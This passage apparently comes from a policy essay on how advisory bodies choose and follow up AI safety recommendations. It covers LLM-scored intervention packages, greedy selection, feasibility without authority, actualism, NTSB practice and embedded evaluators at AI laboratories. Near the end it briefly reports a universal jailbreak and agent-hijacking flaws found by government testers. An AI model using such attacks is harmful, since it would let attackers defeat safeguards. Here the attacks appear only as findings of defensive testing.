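| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 | 1.24 |

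With equal weights, the package for political manipulation contained only one action, which was for technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. The formula tends to produce small packages because every extra action adds to the cost, and any action less popular than the favourite lowers the average support. Data transparency scored 19.74 out of 21 for support. Adding the runner-up, publishers' transparency about their use of AI, which scored 18.90, lowers the average to 19.32, although the public wants both.

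The table also suggests that the actions overlap heavily. Packages of about three actions achieved 95% of the reduction in severity that packages of eleven did. But the same pattern would appear if actions after the third barely affected the language model's output.

When cost had no weight, the search picked nonviable actions in two thirds of those runs. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such actions outright, which amounts to a threshold rule. For political manipulation, this removes nine of the 31 actions and cuts the number of possible packages from two billion to about four million.

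### How far to trust the package scores

The harm reduction in these scores is a language model's estimate of how readers would rate a story. In one story, a labourer sees a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight. With eight actions in place, including fact-checking and lessons in digital literacy, the rewritten article carries an AI label, but the headline still tempts him. Real readers might ignore the label or never see it. The model also assumes that the actions "were enacted via legislation", so the scores account for evasion and weak enforcement only if the model happens to include them.

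The researchers checked the judge against 109 people who rated 18 stories. Its severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with the people's average, and its magnitude ratings at 0.71. These correlations are respectable for single stories, but the score depends on the difference between two versions of a story, where errors are proportionally larger. Rewriting alone might also make a story milder, which the researchers could test by having the model rewrite it with no new law. If this affected all packages equally, it would not change their order, but it would make the effect of one action look closer to the effect of eleven than it is.

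The cost ratings are also flawed because they cover only the burden on whoever takes the action. A government order that companies and publishers check facts is rated 1, while publishers checking all their stories is rated 3. Mandates get low ratings because others bear the burden of complying. A single author's veto can also produce odd results. Government efforts to raise awareness of AI's harms got the lowest possible cost rating on the list for political manipulation, but a national awareness campaign about AI-generated news was rated nonviable on the list for sensationalism.

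Barnett and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept that policymakers have not yet tried. They suggest using the packages to start a discussion. Each run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, so the 42 runs behind the table would have cost roughly $2,500 to $7,600. A ministry could easily afford this, but a panel working with a spreadsheet has easier methods available.

### Simpler ways to build a set

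One option is to reserve a place for each type of risk. This might help because a search across several risks can neglect one of them. When Barnett and colleagues searched for one package against all three harms, with equal weights, 73% of the chosen actions came from the political manipulation list and only two from the unemployment list. Reserved places prevent such neglect without requiring estimates of overlap. However, they can force a panel to take a weak candidate against a small risk instead of a strong second candidate against a large one. In the opening example, all three measures address the same type of incident, so a panel with one place for it would choose A and never consider C.

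Another option is to add candidates one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the set so far. In the opening example, this gives A and then C. This method is also quick. Building a package of five from the 22 viable actions on political manipulation would mean scoring 22 + 21 + 20 + 19 + 18 = 100 packages, half as many as in the genetic algorithm's first generation.

The method is reliable when returns diminish, which *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) formally defines as a candidate never adding more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. If adding a candidate also never makes a set worse, the result is worth at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) applies this guarantee, proved in 1978, to choosing arguments for public deliberation. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and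 Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the method finds the best set if the candidates' contributions simply add up.

The method can still miss the best set. Suppose we are choosing two interventions to prevent 100 incidents. Q and R each stop a different 50, and P stops 60, made up of 30 that Q would stop and 30 that R would stop. The method picks P first, and adding Q or R then stops only 20 more, for a total of 80. Q and R together would have stopped all 100. Dependence is a worse problem. If two candidates have no effect unless they are used together, the method will never pick either one unless the panel has already merged them.

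*An application of portfolio decision heuristics* (Kantu and Durbach, 2024) tried the step-by-step method on 24 research grant proposals at a South African institute. A set of proposals earned a bonus when several of them were excellent on the same criterion, such as the impact of earlier work.

| Proposals to choose | Step by step, share of best possible value | Ranking singly, share of best possible value |
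|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% |

The gain over ranking proposals individually was modest, and it disappeared for sets of six. Kantu and Durbach generated the scores to resemble confidential ones, and the institute never used the method to award grants. They also included only bonuses, so the trial gives little evidence about overlap. A computer can check all 134,596 sets of six from 24 proposals in moments once someone has estimated the interactions. The step-by-step method is more useful when people have to judge each addition as they go.

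The panel can test the set under different assumptions, whatever method produced it. Kantu and Durbach's decision-maker tried five other weightings. The best sets of five and six proposals stayed the same, and the best set of four changed by one proposal at most. Kantu and Durbach also used the referees' highest and lowest ratings to find every set that no other set clearly beat. Three proposals appeared in all of these sets at every size. A panel could accept such proposals quickly and use its meeting to discuss the others.

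CFG applied its scenario test to each option separately, but tests like this work better on sets of options. Suppose one intervention removes 10% of the risk if AI advances quickly and nothing if it advances slowly, and another does the reverse. Each would fail CFG's test, but together they remove 10% in either case.

### When the extra work is worth it

Estimating how candidates interact takes time, and the benefit depends on how strong the interactions are. Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024), in *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, simulated choices among 30 projects with 30 interactions and a budget covering half their total cost. When the interactions were strong, ignoring them produced a set with, on average, half the value of the best one, and changed about 12 of the 30 decisions. When the interactions were weak, the loss was much smaller. In some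 simulations with severe overlap, the set that looked best when each project was judged separately was worse than choosing nothing.

A panel doesn't need to estimate every interaction. In the simulations, including only the largest fifth captured most of the available value. Liesiö and colleagues also examined a real choice among ten research projects, where 32 of the 45 pairs reinforced each other, but by no more than about 5% of a project's own value. Ranking projects individually is reasonable when interactions are that small. Safety measures aimed at the same failure are more likely to resemble A and B, where the second measure adds no value because it overlaps with the first.

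The best time to look for interactions is after the first pass. At five minutes per pair, checking all 45 pairs among ten finalists would take less than four hours, while checking all 19,900 pairs among the 200 candidates on a long list would take more than 1,600. A body that will recommend only one measure can skip this check, and so can one whose finalists address unrelated risks and need different people and money.

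Because the first pass rates each candidate separately, waiting until later to consider overlap can exclude a measure that would be useful in a set. In the opening example, if the first pass had kept only two of the three measures, it would have rejected C before the panel considered overlap. After choosing a set, the panel should therefore list the harms the set would still miss and search the rejected candidates for measures that would prevent those harms.

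## Whether the criteria apply when the screening body has no authority

Many screening bodies choose among changes that only another organization can make. An advisory group may recommend third-party audits, for example, but the laboratory decides whether to let the auditors in. The laboratory is the process owner, the organization that controls the process a candidate intervention would change. The group can't promise that the audits will happen and may never find out whether they worked, so it is fair to ask whether it can use the criteria.

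A body without authority may lack any of three powers, and each matters to a different criterion:

| Power the body lacks | What becomes difficult | Criterion affected |
|---|---|---|
| To compel the change | Making sure that anyone carries out the candidate | Feasibility |
| To see the data | Finding the baseline and the result | Measurable improvement |
| To decide what is on the agenda | Considering anything outside the question somebody else set | Scope, in the sense of remit |

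None of these powers affects reach, which stays the same whoever does the screening.

A body can have one power without the others. A safety team inside a laboratory may see all the data but have no say over releases. A funder sets its own agenda but may never see a laboratory's internal figures, and a regulator may be able to compel a measure yet have to rely on the laboratory's own account of the results. A group that lacks only data needs a disclosure agreement, while one that lacks only control of the agenda needs a broader mandate. If a laboratory asks its advisers how to audit models before release, they can't rate the option of not releasing a model, however good their criteria are.

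### The argument that the criteria fail

The case against using the criteria without authority runs as follows:

1. Feasibility depends on who is acting.
2. The actor is the process owner.
3. The screening body cannot commit the process owner to anything.
4. Measuring an improvement requires the process owner's data.
5. Therefore the body can apply neither feasibility nor measurable improvement as written.

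Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* gives good support to the claim that feasibility depends on the actor. It defines an outcome as feasible if some agent has an available action with a chance of bringing it about. Her example is a vineyard where all the grapes need picking before they go bad. One person could not do it, but a nearby fruit-pickers' union could, so the outcome is feasible. It would still be feasible if the only capable pickers were several countries away, though it might not be worth the cost. On this definition, the person judging feasibility does not have to be the one who acts, so an advisory group can judge whether a laboratory could admit auditors.

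The definition causes problems when the candidate names no real agent. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together. "AI laboratories" may not qualify, since one willing laboratory and five unwilling ones cannot jointly decide anything. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood doubts that feasibility always needs an agent. For example, democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea as institutions gradually grow, even if no person or group could bring it about. A safety practice might spread through an industry in the same way. A panel that expects this should say so, because this prediction differs from "laboratories will adopt the practice".

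The actor is not always the process owner. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a resource hub, which many organizations could build, alongside a national deterrence strategy, which only the US government could adopt. Even when the owner has to make the change, others can influence the owner. A legislature can require audits, a large customer can demand them in a contract, and employees can press for them. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held both developers and governance bodies highly responsible for most risks, so a candidate intervention will often have more than one plausible actor.

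The screening body cannot commit the owner to act, but an intervention can be feasible without that commitment. Under Brennan and Southwood's test, an action is feasible if the actor would succeed by trying, so audits remain feasible even at a laboratory that refuses them.

The test gives a doubtful result when someone cannot even try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot make himself enter the water to save someone. He would succeed if he tried, but many people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible. A company might be in a similar position if any executive who proposed a pause in training would lose their job before the board could vote. Philosophers disagree about such cases, so a panel should record the obstacle next to the rating.

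A screening body's lack of authority may be temporary. An institute that cannot demand a laboratory's data this year might ask parliament for the right to do so, and it could screen that request as one of its candidate interventions.

The claim about data is roughly half right. Outsiders can ask a public model the same test questions before and after a change. But they can't count the employees who can copy the model's weights, or see how the company uses a model before releasing it. A missing baseline is especially damaging because often nobody can collect it later.

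Outsiders may get a false picture when owners choose what to disclose. Suppose ten laboratories adopt a measure that does nothing, and by chance the indicator improves at five and worsens at five. If only the five where it improved publish their results, outsiders will see improvement in every published case. One solution is to make disclosure part of the candidate, so that a laboratory adopting the measure also commits to giving a third party the agreed figures, favorable or not. This makes any improvement measurable, but the owner may find the candidate less attractive.

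A screening body's lack of authority does not make the criteria inapplicable, because neither criterion requires that body to carry out the intervention or own the data. It does rule out a looser test, "Can we do this, and can we check it?", which people used to making their own decisions may be applying without realizing it.

The three criteria also don't account for whether a recommendation would change the owner's decision. A candidate can pass them all even if the owner would never adopt it, or would have adopted it anyway, and recommending it would then achieve nothing.

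### Three ways to deal with adoption

One response is to rate every candidate as if the responsible party had already adopted it. *AI Security Priorities* does this when it describes what its projects could achieve "if implemented". Its effort ratings are meant to cover organizational complexity and coordination as well as money, but its formula omits the chance that the responsible party will act. The paper acknowledges that cost, distribution and organizational capacity can delay or prevent adoption even when a fix exists.

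Conditional ratings assume that an intervention goes ahead, so they stay valid when its owner becomes more or less willing to act, and readers with different powers can all use them. However, they don't indicate which advice people will take. In the paper, the deterrence strategy has a cost-effectiveness of 0.18, and public-private partnerships for large security investments have 0.17. If the partnerships were a quarter more likely to go ahead than the deterrence strategy, they would be the better prospect, but the published scores don't account for that likelihood.

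Another response is to estimate how likely each measure is to be adopted and multiply that probability by the measure's effect. This makes the ranking more realistic, but the panel may not be good at forecasting adoption, since people who understand model security may be poor judges of what a board will do. The forecasts also go out of date quickly, as happened when laboratories changed their positions in 2026. A measure that its owner was already planning will also score very well, even though recommending it adds little.

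A body can also restrict its list to things it can do itself. This removes most of the uncertainty about adoption, but it also removes most of the important candidates. Of the six invented candidates, a small advisory group could perhaps build the resource hub (C) and the agent test suite (E). In the earlier example, these would remove 1% and 3% of total risk, compared with 30% for all six if their effects simply added up. The group could list persuading the laboratory to adopt the others as a candidate, but it would then still have to forecast what the laboratory will decide.

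The most useful combination is a conditional rating followed by a separate forecast of how much the recommendation itself would change.

### Which recommendation makes a difference?

Suppose an advisory group can make one recommendation to a laboratory, and is considering three measures:

- X: test each model for hacking ability before release, which the laboratory already plans to do.
- Y: give employees a protected way to report safety concerns to an outside body.
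- Z: halt training whenever an independent panel asks.

The group estimates how many units of risk each measure would remove, and how likely the laboratory is to carry it out with and without a recommendation. It then calculates:

difference made = effect × (chance of adoption if recommended − chance if not)

| Measure | Effect if adopted | Chance without a recommendation | Chance with one | Expected effect if recommended | Difference made |
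|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 80% | 85% | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 6 | 10% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Z | 20 | 0% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranking by effect gives the order Z, X, Y, ranking by the chance of adoption gives X, Y, Z, and ranking by the difference the group makes gives Y, X, Z. Multiplying the effect by the chance of adoption still puts X first, with 8.5 units, even though 8 of those would happen without the group's help.

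Y's lead over X is fairly secure. The group expects a recommendation to raise Y's chances by 30 percentage points, and Y stays ahead as long as the increase is more than about 8. Z's position is much less certain. It would tie with Y if a recommendation raised its chances to 9% instead of 2%, and few panels could tell those probabilities apart.

The result also depends on what other advisers do. If another institute is about to recommend Y, and its advice alone would raise the chance of adoption to 35%, the group's recommendation would add only 5 percentage points, or 0.3 units. X would then be the better choice.

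A recommendation may also lead a laboratory to adopt a measure sooner, which the formula doesn't count. Suppose X would remove 2 units a year for the next five years, but without a recommendation the laboratory would adopt it a year late. The expected effect is then 85% × 10 = 8.5 with a recommendation and 80% × 8 = 6.4 without one. The difference of 2.1 puts X ahead of Y. A group considering a measure that looks inevitable should therefore ask when the laboratory would adopt it, as well as whether it would.

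### The best act or the best act that somebody will do

Choosing Y over Z means recommending the measure that the laboratory is more likely to adopt, even though the group thinks it is much less valuable. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar choice since the 1970s. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used in 1986 to defend a view called actualism.

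In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agrees to do it, she won't.

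Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree to write the review, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better. Jackson and Pargetter think both that she ought to say no and that she ought to say yes and then write, as Richard Chappell explains in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). She cannot do both, but the first judgement comes from comparing saying no with saying yes, and the second from comparing whole plans. If she did say yes and write the review, she would have had no reason to say no.

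Possibilists and actualists should agree on whether an outside advisory group recommends Y or Z, even though Z may look like the possibilist's choice and Y the actualist's. Woodard argues in *What's wrong with possibilism* that the two camps disagree only about a person's own future actions. Both treat other people's responses as fixed by what those people would do. If Smith's best plan depends on Jones, and Jones would not do his part, both camps agree that Smith should take this into account. A laboratory is a separate agent from an outside advisory group, so under both theories the group should choose its recommendation according to how the laboratory would respond.

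Some moral theories disagree. Woodard notes that rule consequentialists, who judge actions by the best set of rules, consider how other people could best respond instead of how they actually would. An adviser with this view might recommend Z whatever the odds. But Woodard adds that the leading versions of the theory allow exceptions when following the rule would lead to disaster.

Deciding what to recommend also does not settle what the laboratory ought to do. Some philosophers have argued that because a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, she has a duty to decline. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman reply that the best advice can be false. Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

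Douglas Portmore makes a similar distinction between the best the adviser can do and the best Procrastinate can do. In *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), Chappell replies that the argument doesn't really depend on advice. Anyone who knew Procrastinate's habits and wished the student well would be exasperated to see Procrastinate accept, which suggests that accepting is a bad decision.

Whoever is right about Procrastinate, a public advisory body has good reason not to give false advice. Other laboratories and legislators will read its report, and they may believe that Y is the most valuable measure if the group reports that it is. The group can give honest advice by using the possibilists' distinction between conditional and unconditional duties. They hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review but, given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. The group can similarly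 tell the laboratory to adopt Z and, if it will not, to adopt Y. Both parts of this advice are true, and the second doesn't excuse the laboratory from adopting Z.

The philosophical dispute matters more when a laboratory's board is screening measures for its own company, because the board is then predicting its own conduct. Suppose full audits would remove 10 units of risk. If the board agreed to audits but later denied the auditors proper access, the public would trust unsafe models and risk would rise by 5 units. Refusing audits would leave risk unchanged. If the board has a chance *p* of following through, agreeing reduces expected risk by 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) units, which is positive only if *p* is more than one third. The same calculation applies to an outside adviser, so a forecast of adoption should cover what the owner does after agreeing.

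The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a middle position called securitism. Roughly, securitists hold that people should count on their own future actions only if something they can decide or intend now would bring those actions about. A contract that gives auditors access on fixed dates would be a better basis for counting on audits than a promise that next year's executives can drop. Chappell makes a related point in defence of actualism. Under that view, he says, people should correct a fault now if they can, instead of planning around it. A board that doubts its own resolve should therefore add the contract to its list of candidates.

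### Will advisers drop whatever the owner dislikes?

Once advisers forecast adoption, an owner can influence their list by sounding unwilling. Suppose the laboratory lets the group know it dislikes Y, and the group then forecasts a 12% chance that the laboratory will adopt Y if advised to, down from 40%. The difference made by recommending Y falls from 1.8 units to 0.12, and Y drops from first place to last. The laboratory has avoided unwelcome advice just by expressing its dislike. Critics of actualism similarly object that it lets people escape duties by having a bad character.

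The problem gets worse when the laboratory sets the agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme example of a person who could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. If this person would commit murder whenever they did not gamble, comparing gambling with not gambling favours gambling, even though they could have gone to work. Similarly, a laboratory that asks its advisers only whether Y is better than nothing can get them to sincerely endorse Y without Z ever coming up.

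The best reply is to publish both lists, one ranking the measures by their effect if adopted and the other by the difference a recommendation would make. Readers can then see how much benefit is lost because the laboratory is reluctant. The first list is also useful to people in a different position. Z has a 2% chance of adoption because this laboratory does not want it, but a legislature could require it, and new management might be more willing.

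Publishing both lists could reduce the group's influence, because including Z may make the laboratory take the whole report less seriously and so lower Y's chances. Z contributes only 0.4 units, so including it would be a net loss if it lowered Y's chances by more than about 7 percentage points. This risk is real, but the calculation counts only this laboratory's response. It excludes Z's value to other readers and the harm done if advisers get into the habit of leaving out difficult proposals.

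The laboratory may also quote the second list as if it were the group's full opinion. The group can make this harder by stating in both lists that Y is a fallback. Publishing a forecast can also affect the outcome. Supporters of Z may give up when they see 2% beside it, although the figure might also embarrass the laboratory. If the group is concerned about these effects, it could publish the order without the percentages.

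Two lists don't help if the censorship happens earlier, when people decide which ideas to write down or how highly to rate their effects. The group can guard against this by finalizing the effect ratings first and having different people forecast adoption. This may still fail if the group depends on the laboratory for money or access, because its members may lower the effect ratings. Outsiders with no such ties could rate a sample of the same candidates and look for a consistent gap between their ratings and the group's.

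### Authority over part of a process

Some bodies control one stage of a process and can only advise on the next. Suppose a committee inside a laboratory decides who may use a new model before release, while the executives decide when to release it. The committee can give outside testers six weeks with the model. It doesn't have to predict whether anyone else will agree to this step, so it can judge feasibility in the ordinary way.

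But the testing reduces risk only if the executives act on the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that testers find a serious flaw and a 40% chance that the executives would then fix it, and that fixing it before release would remove 10 units of risk. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If the committee assumed it could carry out the whole intervention itself, including the fix, it would expect 5 units.

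The committee could use its control of access to pressure the executives, for instance by withholding the model from the company's own product teams until somebody fixes the flaw. If this raised the chance of a fix to 60%, the expected benefit would be 3 units. But the executives might respond by abolishing the committee's powers and cancelling the outside tests. If the chance of that is *s*, the expected benefit is 3 × (1 − *s*), so the threat is worth making only if *s* is less than one third.

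The committee may also never see data on how much harm the model does after release, though it can count the flaws that testers find and the executives fix beforehand. If it wants to claim that testing reduces harm, it will need an agreement to get that data from whoever holds it, preferably before the first test begins.

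## How bodies that can only recommend choose and follow up their proposals

For almost sixty years, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated plane crashes, derailments, ship collisions and other transport accidents, and recommended changes that only regulators, companies or legislatures can make. Most AI bodies have less power than the NTSB, which cannot compel anyone to act but has two other powers that an advisory body may lack. Congress lets its investigators do whatever an investigation needs, including inspecting records, and the board decides for itself what to recommend.

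### How the NTSB words its recommendations

Each recommendation names a problem, an action to correct it, and an addressee, which NTSB's *Status Explanation* describes as the entity "best able to act on a problem". According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, staff try to make every recommendation "actionable, effective, and measurable". For example, NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) add a procedure to its inspectors' manual for transferring oversight of an airline going through a merger, bankruptcy or similar upheaval, and anyone can check whether the manual now contains one.

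Feasibility matters much less at this stage. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the board considers whether a change could stop an accident from recurring, not whether it would be easy. The board does no cost-benefit analysis because it thinks the recipient can judge the value better, and recipients complain about this. One recommendation was to put breathalyzers for operators on all trains. The railroad regulator estimated that they would cost $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain, and did not pursue the recommendation.

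But the same policy produced positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The board first recommended it in 1970, knowing that the technology did not yet exist. Congress eventually made it compulsory for certain railroads, some of which had not finished installing it by January 2019. NTSB (2023) reports that all of them have now done so. A strict feasibility screen in 1970 would have rejected the idea, although adoption took a law and about fifty years.

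### Who has to answer

The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA and the railroad and highway regulators, to answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board must publish both the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. For recommendations on airline operations, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any missed deadline.

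That duty does not extend to companies, states or trade associations. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year. The board then gives each recommendation a status. The main ones are:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The recipient has not yet replied |
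| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would comply |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked, or an equivalent |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the board that it was wrong |

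A duty to reply lets others challenge a recipient's reasons for refusing, even though it doesn't force the recipient to act. The FAA rejected the handover procedure because it thought its existing guidance and software were enough. The board disagreed and closed the recommendation in 2025, marking the FAA's response unacceptable, and the exchange is public. The "reconsidered" status is just as useful, because recipients have little reason to argue honestly with a body that never admits a recommendation was bad.

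### What an 82% acceptance rate means

The board's annual report states that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed, or about 10,700. The board has issued more than 15,700 in all, so recipients have probably carried out closer to 70% of the total. GAO misreports the 82% as the share of recommendations the board had closed. That share would have been about 92%, since about 1,200 of roughly 15,000 recommendations were still open at the time.

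The acceptance rate for NTSB recommendations has changed little in decades. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. These are probably running totals, since single years can differ a good deal from them. In 2025, for example, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%.

Recommendations that an agency has refused but the board keeps open do not count against the board's all-time rate. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, including 62 to the highway safety regulator and 60 to the FAA. Closing them all as failures would lower that rate only to about 81%. But the same agencies completed just 36 recommendations that year, and completing all 197 would take more than five years at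 that pace.

A more serious limitation is that the rate measures compliance rather than safety. The board asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging operators to manage risk systematically. The regulator did so in March 2025, and the board lists the recommendation as adopted, whether or not any operator has changed anything. But the rate also leaves out changes that people make without a formal recommendation. The board counted 356 of these in 2025. Boston's transit authority, for example, began fitting cameras to its streetcars after investigators explained how they would help.

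After a midair collision killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board issued urgent recommendations in March on separating helicopters from airliners there. The board reports that the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its full investigation ended a year after the collision with 50 recommendations, and it named the FAA's failure to adopt earlier advice on avoiding collisions as a contributing factor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

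NTSB (2026) then warned lawmakers that a proposed bill would leave out many of its recommendations. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that Congress was still deadlocked over them in late July. Advice worked fastest when the disaster was recent and one official could act on it alone.

### The Most Wanted List

With more than a thousand recommendations open at any time, the board needed a way to choose which to push. From 1990 it published a Most Wanted List. For the 2019–2020 edition, its offices put forward 15 issues and senior staff scored each from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

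| Criterion | Weight | Score for crash-resistant helicopter fuel systems | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Likelihood of success within two years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| External support | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Number of open recommendations | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total (maximum 45) | | | 22 |

Issues with at least 30 points were to go to the board's five members. An issue with top marks for risk could pass with a 2 on everything else (20 + 4 + 4 + 2), while one with a 1 for risk could not pass, because perfect scores elsewhere would bring it only to 29. This is a sensible way to give danger priority over convenience.

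The staff and the board then overrode much of the result. Nine issues reached 30 points. Staff dropped three of them, including distracted driving and operating, which they thought the agency had already pushed enough. They added one that had fallen short, because they had scored it first and felt they had been harsher on it than on later ones. The board members, some of whom worried how a list of fewer than ten would look, restored distraction and added three more issues. The helicopter fuel systems, which had scored 22 points, returned as part of a broader issue after a recent high-profile crash.

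Some of these changes were reasonable, since correcting for the order of scoring is good practice and a recent crash may make people more willing to act. But GAO had to interview the people involved to reconstruct the reasons, because the documents did not explain why some issues had advanced and others had not. The board agreed to record its evaluations and publish its reasons in future.

NTSB's *Making the Most Wanted List* shows that for the last edition of the list, the board also replaced likelihood of success as a criterion with the potential benefit from its own advocacy, including whether its "unique voice" could get a recommendation adopted. This is close to asking what difference a recommendation makes, which is a better question for an adviser than how likely success is.

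The evidence that the list worked is thin. Of the 268 recommendations in the 2019–2020 edition, the NTSB had closed 35 by January 2020 and 44, or 16%, by its later count. Neither figure shows how many it would have closed without the list. GAO interviewed ten recipients, and none said the list had influenced them, since they were already dealing with the board about each recommendation. The sample was small, though, and regulators have an obvious reason not to admit that publicity swayed them.

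Campaigners made more use of the list. One group cited it to a state legislature when arguing for devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. The list may therefore have worked mostly by helping people who could put pressure on recipients. The board ended it in 2023, saying that social media and a less rigid approach would serve its advocacy better. It credited the list with progress in areas including train control, fuel tanks and child seats, but without a comparison, these successes cannot show what the list contributed.

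### Government institutes that test AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, cannot compel developers to act and has no legal right to their data. It tests unreleased models because developers let it. Ministers set its remit. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and directed it towards serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and away from bias and freedom of speech. The institute chooses its own research within that remit, and it screened its Alignment Project grants against the five published criteria described earlier.

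The institute's findings have changed safeguards in at least two documented cases. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its defenses against biological misuse, and that these reports led to engineering fixes and changes in enforcement. Anthropic reported the same month that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any harmful question. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

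The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

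These cases show that a body with no authority can get a laboratory to act quickly. But they are the easiest cases, because the flaws were specific and the laboratory could fix them alone and plainly wanted to. A recommendation to delay a profitable release would be a much harder test of the institutes' influence. The accounts also come from the companies, which chose what to publish. Neither institute has a public register like the NTSB's showing which findings a company disputed or ignored, so nobody can calculate how often companies accept their recommendations.

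### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are private bodies with potentially far more access. The promise had few details at first. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first partner, but admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

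On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others published conditions they thought essential. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they assess, and whose pay never depends on their findings. It also calls for several evaluator organizations in each company, all free to report their disagreements. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluation work.

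The sharpest dispute was over publication. Dario Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information. The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who learns how one laboratory trains its models could later work for another, but the same details may be what reveals a danger.

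Within days Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which also carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow investigation, at present of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
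| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company computers and access to internal systems. They may not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, although it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

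The reported terms cover what METR can see and publish. They don't let METR stop a training run or a release, and they don't require Anthropic to respond to its recommendations. METR's influence therefore depends on whether a critical report would embarrass Anthropic or prompt someone else to act.

OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, which include METR and Apollo Research, but judges that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, a much easier standard to meet.

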